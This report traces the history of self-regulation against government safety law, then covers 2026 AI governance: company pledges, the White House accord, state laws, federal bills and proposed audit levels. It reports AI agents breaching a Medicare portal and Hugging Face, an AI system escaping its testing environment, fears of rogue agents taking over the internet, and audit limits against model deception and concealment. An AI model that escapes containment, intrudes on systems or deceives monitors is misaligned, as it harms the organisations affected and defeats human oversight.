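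A second common belief, that industry writes weaker rules, holds for Responsible Care and for the car makers' braking pledge, which was weaker than the federal rule that followed. It fits the nuclear operators' institute least, because the institute's inspectors looked for more than compliance. Congress also wrote weak rules, such as the 1838 steamboat law. Industry rules can also be too strict when they apply to a competitor's product, as Hydrolevel and the makers of plastic conduit found.

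Campaigners in these cases rarely drafted technical rules, and the quality of the rules depended largely on what specialists had ready when the campaign succeeded. When the parents of the *E. coli* victims pressed the government for better meat inspection, Pillsbury's method was already more than twenty years old. Critics argue that public campaigns produce badly designed rules, and the 1906 food and drug law supports them, since it failed to control the patent medicines that had caused so much of the outcry. Car safety is the strongest counterexample, because the agency that Congress created after Nader's campaign copied its first standards from engineers and government buyers, and the equipment they covered saved many lives.

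### Cases that nobody remembers

These eleven regimes are well known partly because they lasted, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose industries set up 40 schemes to police themselves and governments pass 10 safety laws, and four of each survive. A historian who studied only the survivors might conclude that both routes work equally well, even though 10 percent of the schemes lasted and 40 percent of the laws did.

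Official reviews can have the same defect. The OECD's *Industry Self Regulation* draws on 23 case studies from its mostly rich member countries, in sectors such as advertising, toys and video games. Governments, businesses and others supplied the material, and most of it was not independently evaluated. The OECD states that the cases leave out areas where self-regulation did not work, so they can show how a good scheme operates but not how often schemes succeed.

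### Leaded petrol and the missing research

In 1922 researchers at General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking and allowed more powerful cars. Doctors already knew lead was a poison. General Motors paid the federal Bureau of Mines to study the new fuel, and by 1924 the contract gave the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, a veto over what the bureau published, according to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*.

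That October, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and 35 others fell severely ill. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the fuel. The day after the fifth death, the bureau released findings that cleared it.

The Surgeon General, the head of the federal Public Health Service, called a conference for May 20, 1925. An Ethyl representative described the additive as an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, thought companies should have to prove such a substance harmless before selling it widely. Most public health officials there wanted proof of harm before a ban. Ethyl suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of leading scientists to investigate.

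The committee compared 252 men in Ohio:

| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers, garage workers and filling station staff who used leaded petrol | 134 |
| Men in similar jobs who used unleaded petrol | 57 |
| Workers in two factories with heavy lead dust | 61 |

The drivers had used the fuel for about two years. After seven months the committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting" it, provided that officials regulated how companies distributed and used it. But the committee also warned that small amounts of lead stored in the body might cause chronic disease over a longer time, and it urged Congress to pay for continued research. Congress did not provide the money, and Ethyl's own scientists did the later studies.

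The Environmental Protection Agency proposed the first federal health-based limit in February 1972, nearly 47 years after the conference, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. Scientists have since linked leaded petrol to lower intelligence in children and to heart disease and early death in adults, according to the review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. Algeria's service stations, the last in the world to sell it to drivers, stopped in July 2021. In UN News' *End of leaded fuel use a ‘milestone for multilateralism’*, the UN Secretary-General estimates that ending its use will prevent more than a million premature deaths a year.

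Industry deserves much of the blame, but the committee had no financial stake that would explain its decision. It relied on a short study of a poison that builds up slowly, and on a rule of thumb that favoured allowing sales until someone proved harm. The government then left the follow-up research to the company with the most to lose from it.

### Tobacco and the red flag

Cigarette makers promised research too. In January 1954, weeks after American newspapers reported that tobacco tar had caused cancer in mice, the main companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They called their customers' health "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and announced a committee to fund research on smoking. For decades they told the public that nobody had proved the link with cancer. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired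 to deceive smokers. Congress gave the FDA authority over cigarettes in 2009, 55 years after the promise. The tobacco companies had set no target that outsiders could check, such as the car makers' 2022 deadline for fitting automatic brakes.

Rules can also fail by being too strict. The British Locomotive Act of 1865, often called the Red Flag Act, required a person carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. It limited speed to four miles per hour on open roads and two in towns, and required a crew of at least three. Members of Parliament were responding to real dangers, since steam engines weighing 12 tons or more frightened horses and had caused fatal accidents. But the horse-drawn carriage trade and the railways, which stood to lose business, had also lobbied for tight limits.

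Parliament loosened the flag rule in 1878 but applied the same low speed limits to light motor cars when they appeared in the 1880s and 1890s. It raised the limit to 14 miles per hour in 1896. Some writers blame the Act for Britain's late start in car making. That is plausible, but the Act's effect is hard to separate from that of the German and French engineers who built the first successful petrol cars. The Act fits Stigler's theory well, since a rival trade used a real hazard to slow its competitor.

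National Prohibition is probably the clearest failure of a public campaign. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which had helped win the 1906 food and drug law, also campaigned to ban alcohol. The ban took effect in 1920 and lasted less than 14 years, partly because millions of Americans would not obey it.

### Disasters that changed little

Disasters often produce no law, as with the steamboat explosions of 1824 and 1830. Balleisen and colleagues suggest that mass shootings in the United States and the hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may be recent examples of crises that led to no significant regulatory change. Their chapter closes *Policy Shock*, a 2017 collection on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. They quote an earlier judgment that the link between crises and regulation "remains virtually unexamined" in historical research.

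The collection's editors chose cases in which some change typically followed a crisis and asked what kind of change it was, so the collection does not measure how often crises lead to rules. One editor, Wiener (2014), lists possible responses in *Recalibrating Risk*, and several appear in the American cases. Congress raised penalties after the Moselle explosion and reorganised aviation's regulators after the collisions of the 1950s. Utilities took on more of their own policing after Three Mile Island. Governments can also replace officials, require disclosure or fund research, and some responses are only cosmetic.

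Wiener thinks the shock depends on what people were used to, so an accident in a safe industry may cause more scandal than one in a dangerous industry. This would help explain why Three Mile Island, which released little radiation, changed its industry within months, while steamboats killed hundreds of people before Congress acted. He also lists two kinds of institution that could prepare governments to learn from a crisis, temporary inquiry commissions and permanent accident investigators, and doesn't prefer either. President Carter appointed a commission after Three Mile Island, while American aviation has had separate investigators since 1938.

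### Studies of many schemes at once

Researchers who count failures along with successes are less optimistic about voluntary schemes than the best-known examples suggest. The largest review here is RSPB's *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), from a British bird conservation charity. Its researchers searched for published assessments and found enough information to score 161 schemes, just over half of them in the European Union. They gave each scheme up to three scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1:

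| Measure | Share of assessed schemes that did poorly |
|---|---|
| Did members meet the targets? | 64 percent |
| Were the targets ambitious? | 78 percent |
| Did enough firms join? | 57 percent |

The researchers averaged each scheme's scores and also multiplied them. A scheme with ambitious targets that its members met, but which few firms joined, would score 1, 1 and 0. Its average would be 0.67, but its impact, the product of the scores, would be zero, because a strict promise from a few firms changes little. Of the schemes, 82 percent did poorly on at least one measure.

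Schemes did better when they worked alongside laws or taxes, or under a credible threat of regulation. Of these schemes, 34 percent scored at least a medium on everything assessed, against 8 percent of the others. But the others included schemes for which the researchers had no information about the policy around them. The researchers also grouped existing rules with threatened ones, so the effect of a threat cannot be separated from that of a law.

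The review is also limited because fewer than a fifth of the schemes had all three scores, and for most of them the researchers could not tell whether the scheme had caused any improvement. The charity's conclusion that voluntary schemes rarely replace regulation matches its interests, because it campaigns for environmental law. Its finding that most schemes set easy targets is harder to dismiss, because Responsible Care and the braking pledge also set easy targets.

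Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied a sample of American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which ones kept a promise to police themselves. Plants followed through more often when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when the plants had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep the promise.

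A plant that promises reform under threat of penalties may mainly want the threat to go away. If so, regulators would do better to inspect often than to use such threats to get promises. Legal scholar Jodi Short, one of the study's two researchers, told Ruvinsky in *Virtue or Else* that activists can help by providing "another source of surveillance".

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of plants that had committed to self-policing. Unplanned releases of toxic pollution fell at those plants on average, but there was strong evidence of a fall only at plants that already had clean records. A commitment to self-policing therefore seems to give inspectors little reason to spend less time on a plant unless its record is already clean.

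Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, a project for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, examines occasions when scientists or companies organised on their own to control a dangerous technology. Loke began with 20 leads and kept six cases that he judged similar enough to AI development and well enough documented. In the two most successful, physicists kept nuclear research from Germany in 1939 and 1940, and biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed limits on experiments with recombinant DNA.

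Loke found that such efforts were more likely when the danger was visible, the field was small, and respected scientists and journals supported them. The prospect of government action also made them more likely. Biologists at Asilomar largely wanted to avoid rules written by outsiders, although the physicists had faced no such threat. This fits Short and Toffel's result, since a threat could prompt people to organise without making them do what they promised.

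Loke presents these factors as tentative. He gave each lead an hour or two, scored it by his own judgement, and ended up with several cases from biology. In most of the six cases, governments later made the private rules official policy, as American health officials did when they made the Asilomar limits a condition of research funding.

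## AI safety rules in 2026: company pledges, public campaigns and bills

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have written their own safety rules since 2023. By December 2026, three states had put some of those rules into law, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump. Congress was considering several bills but had passed none. Which of these efforts prevails will determine who writes, enforces and pays for the rules.

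### Promises the companies wrote themselves

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's White House. The commitments included letting outsiders test models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers needed to run a copy of a model) and helping people recognise AI-made audio and video. Nine more companies signed over the following year. The White House set no deadlines and appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

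In the 2025 study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that made the commitments on what each had made public. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security would also have scored zero if it had published nothing about it, so the study is better evidence that outsiders could not verify the promises than that the companies broke them.

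In a safety framework, an AI company names dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and says what protections it will add when tests show that a model is close to having them. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025, and four more joined them later. By the end of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 published frameworks.

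A developer can also rewrite its framework. The first version of Anthropic's framework committed the company to stop training more capable models if its protections fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that stopping would not help anyone if its competitors carried on.

Four of the companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The founders set it up to share research, good practice and warnings about threats, not to inspect its members. Under this approach, the developers write and enforce their own rules and pay for the work.

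AI companies have also asked for legislation, on and off. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023. By August 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* builds on the White House commitments and on the tests that companies arrange with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department.

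### The call to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that if AI systems begin doing AI research, progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing such research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

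On September 12 Amodei published a long essay making a similar case and warning that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months. Three other AI CEOs agreed the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed by lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that evening, adding that the details needed work.

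Each of Amodei's three proposals is harder to carry out than the one before. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help. Last, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states, above all China. Of these agreements, Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses was the most feasible and a speed limit on AI that improves itself the hardest. He accepted that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones.

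David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, since established firms have often asked for rules that suited them, but Sacks offered no evidence that this was the companies' intent. OpenAI did later make some decisions that set it back commercially. Altman said the company would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do, and on September 28 it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Neither step limits how fast the industry moves, and no company has published a limit that outsiders could hold it to.

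### The accord of September 29

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six business leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six as Amodei, Musk (whose xAI is now part of SpaceX), Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which also build large models, are not on the list.

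The accord sets out four voluntary steps, none of which concerns the pace of development. It leaves room for Congress to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". Some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he expected the companies to police each other because "their companies are at stake" if something went wrong. But all four steps take place inside each company, and none lets one signatory inspect another.

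At first the accord had no deadlines. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, and on December 3 its leaders and the companies agreed on dates:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an internal team to monitor the safety of models | December 31, 2026 |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 |
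| Write the standards for internal controls | January 31, 2027 |
| Set up an independent committee to review how well the company keeps the accord | January 31, 2027 |

Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the companies must finish the standards. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the news site Semafor, adds that the parties have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. Until they do, a company could meet every deadline while monitoring very little. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, confirms the dates but reports no results, because the first date is still weeks away.

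The companies write the standards and choose and pay the auditors, much as manufacturers paid Underwriters' Laboratories. The task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is the nearest thing to an enforcer, but it cannot penalize a company that misses a deadline, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

The administration exerts a stronger kind of control, though it has published no rules for it. In August the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". In early December Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, still described its approach as amounting to approval before release. This is hard to reconcile with Trump's promise, on the day of the accord, that the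 government would not support "guardrails" on AI. The practice resembles the FDA's power over drugs, except that nobody outside the government knows what standard a model must meet, and a later president could end it without asking Congress.

AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that since October 9 all AI companies have also had to report security incidents to the government, with no stated penalties. That would be a big change, but AiSeek is a machine-written news page, so its report is weak evidence. Accounts of the December meeting still describe the accord as nonbinding.

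### Campaigners after a summer of incidents

The public push for safety rules grew stronger when AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, began breaking into other organisations' systems. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. In July the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also alarmed lawmakers that summer.

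Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most industries in this history were less open, but the Medicare breach shows the limits of leaving disclosure to the company.

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety noted in its newsletter that month that public attention to the danger had surged. The chief executives' call to slow down came days later. Coxon's warning may explain the timing of their call better than its content, since Amodei and hundreds of his employees had asked for much the same thing in July.

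On September 16, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate. ARI, which published the letter, signed it alongside Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group. Above all, they wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and for a federal law that states could add to. They welcomed the companies' voluntary transparency but said it reached "only as far as tech companies will allow". They left the content of the standards to the government and did not say who should pay for the audits.

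Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. On November 12 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The court has not ruled yet. If the plaintiffs win, it could order a company to stop development, but it would be poorly placed to write the technical rules for resuming it.

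Polls show public support for the campaigners' aims. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. A poll for Transformer, the newsletter that Hashim and colleagues write, found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. Polls like these don't measure how much people care, but local votes on data centres suggest stronger feelings. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states on November 3, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Many of those voters, however, were worried about electricity bills, water and pollution.

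AI companies and their executives also fund political campaigns over AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. OpenAI's Greg Brockman is one of the main donors to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules. A campaign for or against AI rules may therefore represent company interests as well as the public's.

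### State laws after a veto

California came close to passing the first binding American law on frontier AI in 2024. Its legislature approved SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

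Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state's emergency services office about a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. It does not require outside audits.

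SB 53 mostly turned leading developers' existing promises into legal duties, just as the new federal car safety agency made engineers' standards mandatory in 1967. A company still decides what its framework contains, but it must now follow the one it publishes. Developers pay for compliance, and California's taxpayers pay for enforcement.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws and California's SB 53 share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on SB 53's first year, Ziosi and colleagues think that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert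 group that Newsom appointed after the veto, so the report is partly an insider's view.

### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party. Its duties depend on a developer's size, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Developer | Test | Added duties |
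|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million, and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pass a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion, and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

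A verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which under the bill means that the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Catastrophic risk means a material chance that a model contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as help with a biological weapon or escape from the developer's control. Two honest verifiers could weigh the benefits differently, and the developer would choose which one to hire. To limit that conflict of interest, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verifiers, and Congress's audit office would report every year on how independent they were.

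The July bill would also have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. No federal official could have restricted a model on those grounds in any other way, so the bill would have replaced the White House's informal holds with a narrower power that courts could review.

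OpenAI endorsed the bill's audits on September 15, the first time it had backed a federal requirement of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It supported only parts of the bill. ARI objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations. After the Hugging Face incident, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

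The bill's compute threshold may already be out of date. On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Under the July text, a company counts as a frontier developer once it has trained a single model above the threshold, so the law might still cover Anthropic but would not cover a rival that had only trained models below it. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold by rule, but the summary lists no power to lower it.

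Anthropic's own draft set the threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The company had been circulating the draft in Congress before Politico published it on October 16. Sacks complained that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Safety advocates complained that it was too weak. Evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought this arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was, and that business interests were winning out over safety.

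Hashim's last point is hard to answer, because the draft would have made the government go through a court to act against Anthropic, which wrote it. The argument is weaker for the draft as a whole, since its threshold was lower than the FRONTIER Act's and would have covered more companies. Anthropic wanted a particular kind of law, as the aviation companies did in the 1920s.

### Three stronger bills

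In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework instead of a bill. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that usually writes voluntary standards, would set binding ones for frontier models. Government and private testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that companies complied, with penalties to be decided later. A committee aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that national security experts would handle tests related to biological or nuclear weapons, while private testers might check whether agents deceive their operators.

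By early December three more detailed proposals were on the table. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff of California had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had followed their November outline of the SAFE AI Act with a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but Hashim and colleagues describe large differences:

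| Proposal | Who sets the standards | Who tests or checks | What could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verifiers | A government order against a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator, through licensing | Independent verifiers | Refusal of approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators working inside the companies | An order from the Commerce Secretary |

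The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills that deals with the speed of development. It would let CAISI require a company to state a limit on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into them, and to keep to it. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed others. The bill is close to what the July signatories asked for, except that it covers only one country.

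Taxpayers would presumably pay for the government's evaluators, unless Congress charged developers a fee as it does drug companies. Under the other two bills, a private verifier would do the checking, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act had the developer hire that verifier.

The SAFE AI Act also has a serious weakness in its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, they would start in December 2028. However, CAISI would need time to hire evaluators good enough to test models inside the companies that built them, so a shorter delay might lead to poor inspections.

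Jacobs said "no industry gets to police itself" when she introduced the outline, according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, stressed clear rules and room for states to act. She is the only Republican on any of the three proposals. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, is still talking to her but has not joined the revised bill.

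### The dispute over preemption

For most of 2025 and 2026, the argument in Washington was more about whether a federal law should displace state laws than about what it should require. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan to discourage states from regulating AI for years. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Supporters of preemption say a company with one model should not have to meet fifty sets of rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal AI law can help consumers and industry only if it is "a unifying, preemptive statute". Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, also wants a federal standard to deal with what he calls a patchwork of state laws. The patchwork is small so far, since only three states have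 frontier safety laws and they share the same core.

The first bipartisan draft from Trahan and Obernolte, the Great American AI Act, proposed in June to override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It divided people who wanted regulation. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would do more harm than the rest of the draft would do good.

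In July the sponsors narrowed the clause. The FRONTIER Act would still have barred states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, but it left them free to act on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. According to Trahan's office, the change won the support of Public Knowledge, a technology policy group. But in September Public Knowledge signed the coalition letter, which asked Congress to let states go beyond the federal rules.

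By December the sponsors of all three bills had backed down, and none of their proposals overrides a stronger state law. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable, but the shift is among sponsors, most of them Democrats. Republicans who want a single national standard still have votes in the Senate and the president's support.

### Rules in Europe and plans in Britain

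The European Union's first detailed rules are a code of practice, written by independent experts, that explains how makers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act, a binding law. The experts consulted about 1,000 people and organisations before the code was published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it obeys the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The companies pay for their own testing. The European Commission enforces the law and was due to gain the power to fine these companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover in August 2026. Britain has no equivalent. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency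 of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, incident reporting and independent checks. According to Business Quarter, Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

### A new Congress in January

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On September 16, a bipartisan group led by Trahan and Beyer urged House leaders to act immediately. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

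Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, and Cantwell would be in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, which gives her framework a much better chance than it had in October. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, has been working on an AI bill without her.

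Democrats will still need Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Trump said in September that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, but his administration has been holding back models. The accord he signed also allows its steps to be made law. A law based on those steps would probably be the easiest to pass, and it would let the companies keep writing their own standards.

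## How far the historical cases apply to AI

Critics have cited the steamboat and food laws to argue against SB 1047, the California AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Other writers cite the older industries to argue for outside audits, industry self-policing or an approval agency like the FDA. The historical cases support some of these arguments better than others.

### Old laws as a case against SB 1047

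The 1838 steamboat law told inspectors to judge whether boilers were sound but not how. Critics of SB 1047 see the same flaw in that bill, which left technical details to a state agency and a new Board of Frontier Models. The steamboat record supports only the narrower lesson that a law should give someone the job of setting a common test. The 1838 law failed because it gave nobody that job, while the 1852 Act, which worked, set a pressure test and also let supervising inspectors issue regulations every year.

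The 1906 food and drug law is a better comparison. It regulated a medicine's label more than its effects. SB 1047 covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million, whatever the model could do. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that a training run of that size would cost about $155 million in 2024 but $31 million by 2029. The bill let the state change the compute threshold from 2027 but not the $100 million minimum, so it could eventually have covered very few models.

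The critics also warn that industry could have influenced the new board, as the big packers influenced the meat law. This warning is less convincing, because the packers came to welcome inspection once taxpayers paid for it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Britain's Red Flag Act is also a loose comparison, because it limited how fast anyone could drive, while SB 1047 would mainly have required developers to take precautions.

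### Audits without a disaster first

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts with access to confidential information check AI companies' safety claims. They point out that drug approval and stricter aviation rules followed disasters, and hope AI can get rigorous audits without a disaster first. Some of them work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI, so they have a stake in the proposal.

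Five of the eleven regimes described earlier did not closely follow a disaster, so it is realistic to hope that effective AI rules could also come without one. But in each of the five, something else applied pressure, such as fire claims, foreign bans on American meat or investors who would not back airlines. Brundage and colleagues expect customers, investors, insurers and government buyers to apply that pressure to AI. They cite Underwriters' Laboratories as proof that companies will pay for certification if buyers avoid products without it. Buyers wanted its label largely because it affected their insurance rates, and AI has little comparable yet.

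The proposal has four levels of assurance:

| Level | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Estimated cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months testing one system, plus some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months of work, partial access to the model's internals, and staff interviews | Secret training runs and long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
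| 3, high | Years of continuous monitoring, full access, and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading companies. At level 1, the auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

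The higher levels also guard against a finding that is true of one model but misleading about the company. An audit might clear a public chatbot and miss an internal version with fewer safeguards. Merrill's laboratory had a similar problem when bad factories submitted good samples, so it sent inspectors to the factories. An AI company can change its product much faster than a factory can, by altering a filter or giving the model a new tool, so an audit can be out of date within days.

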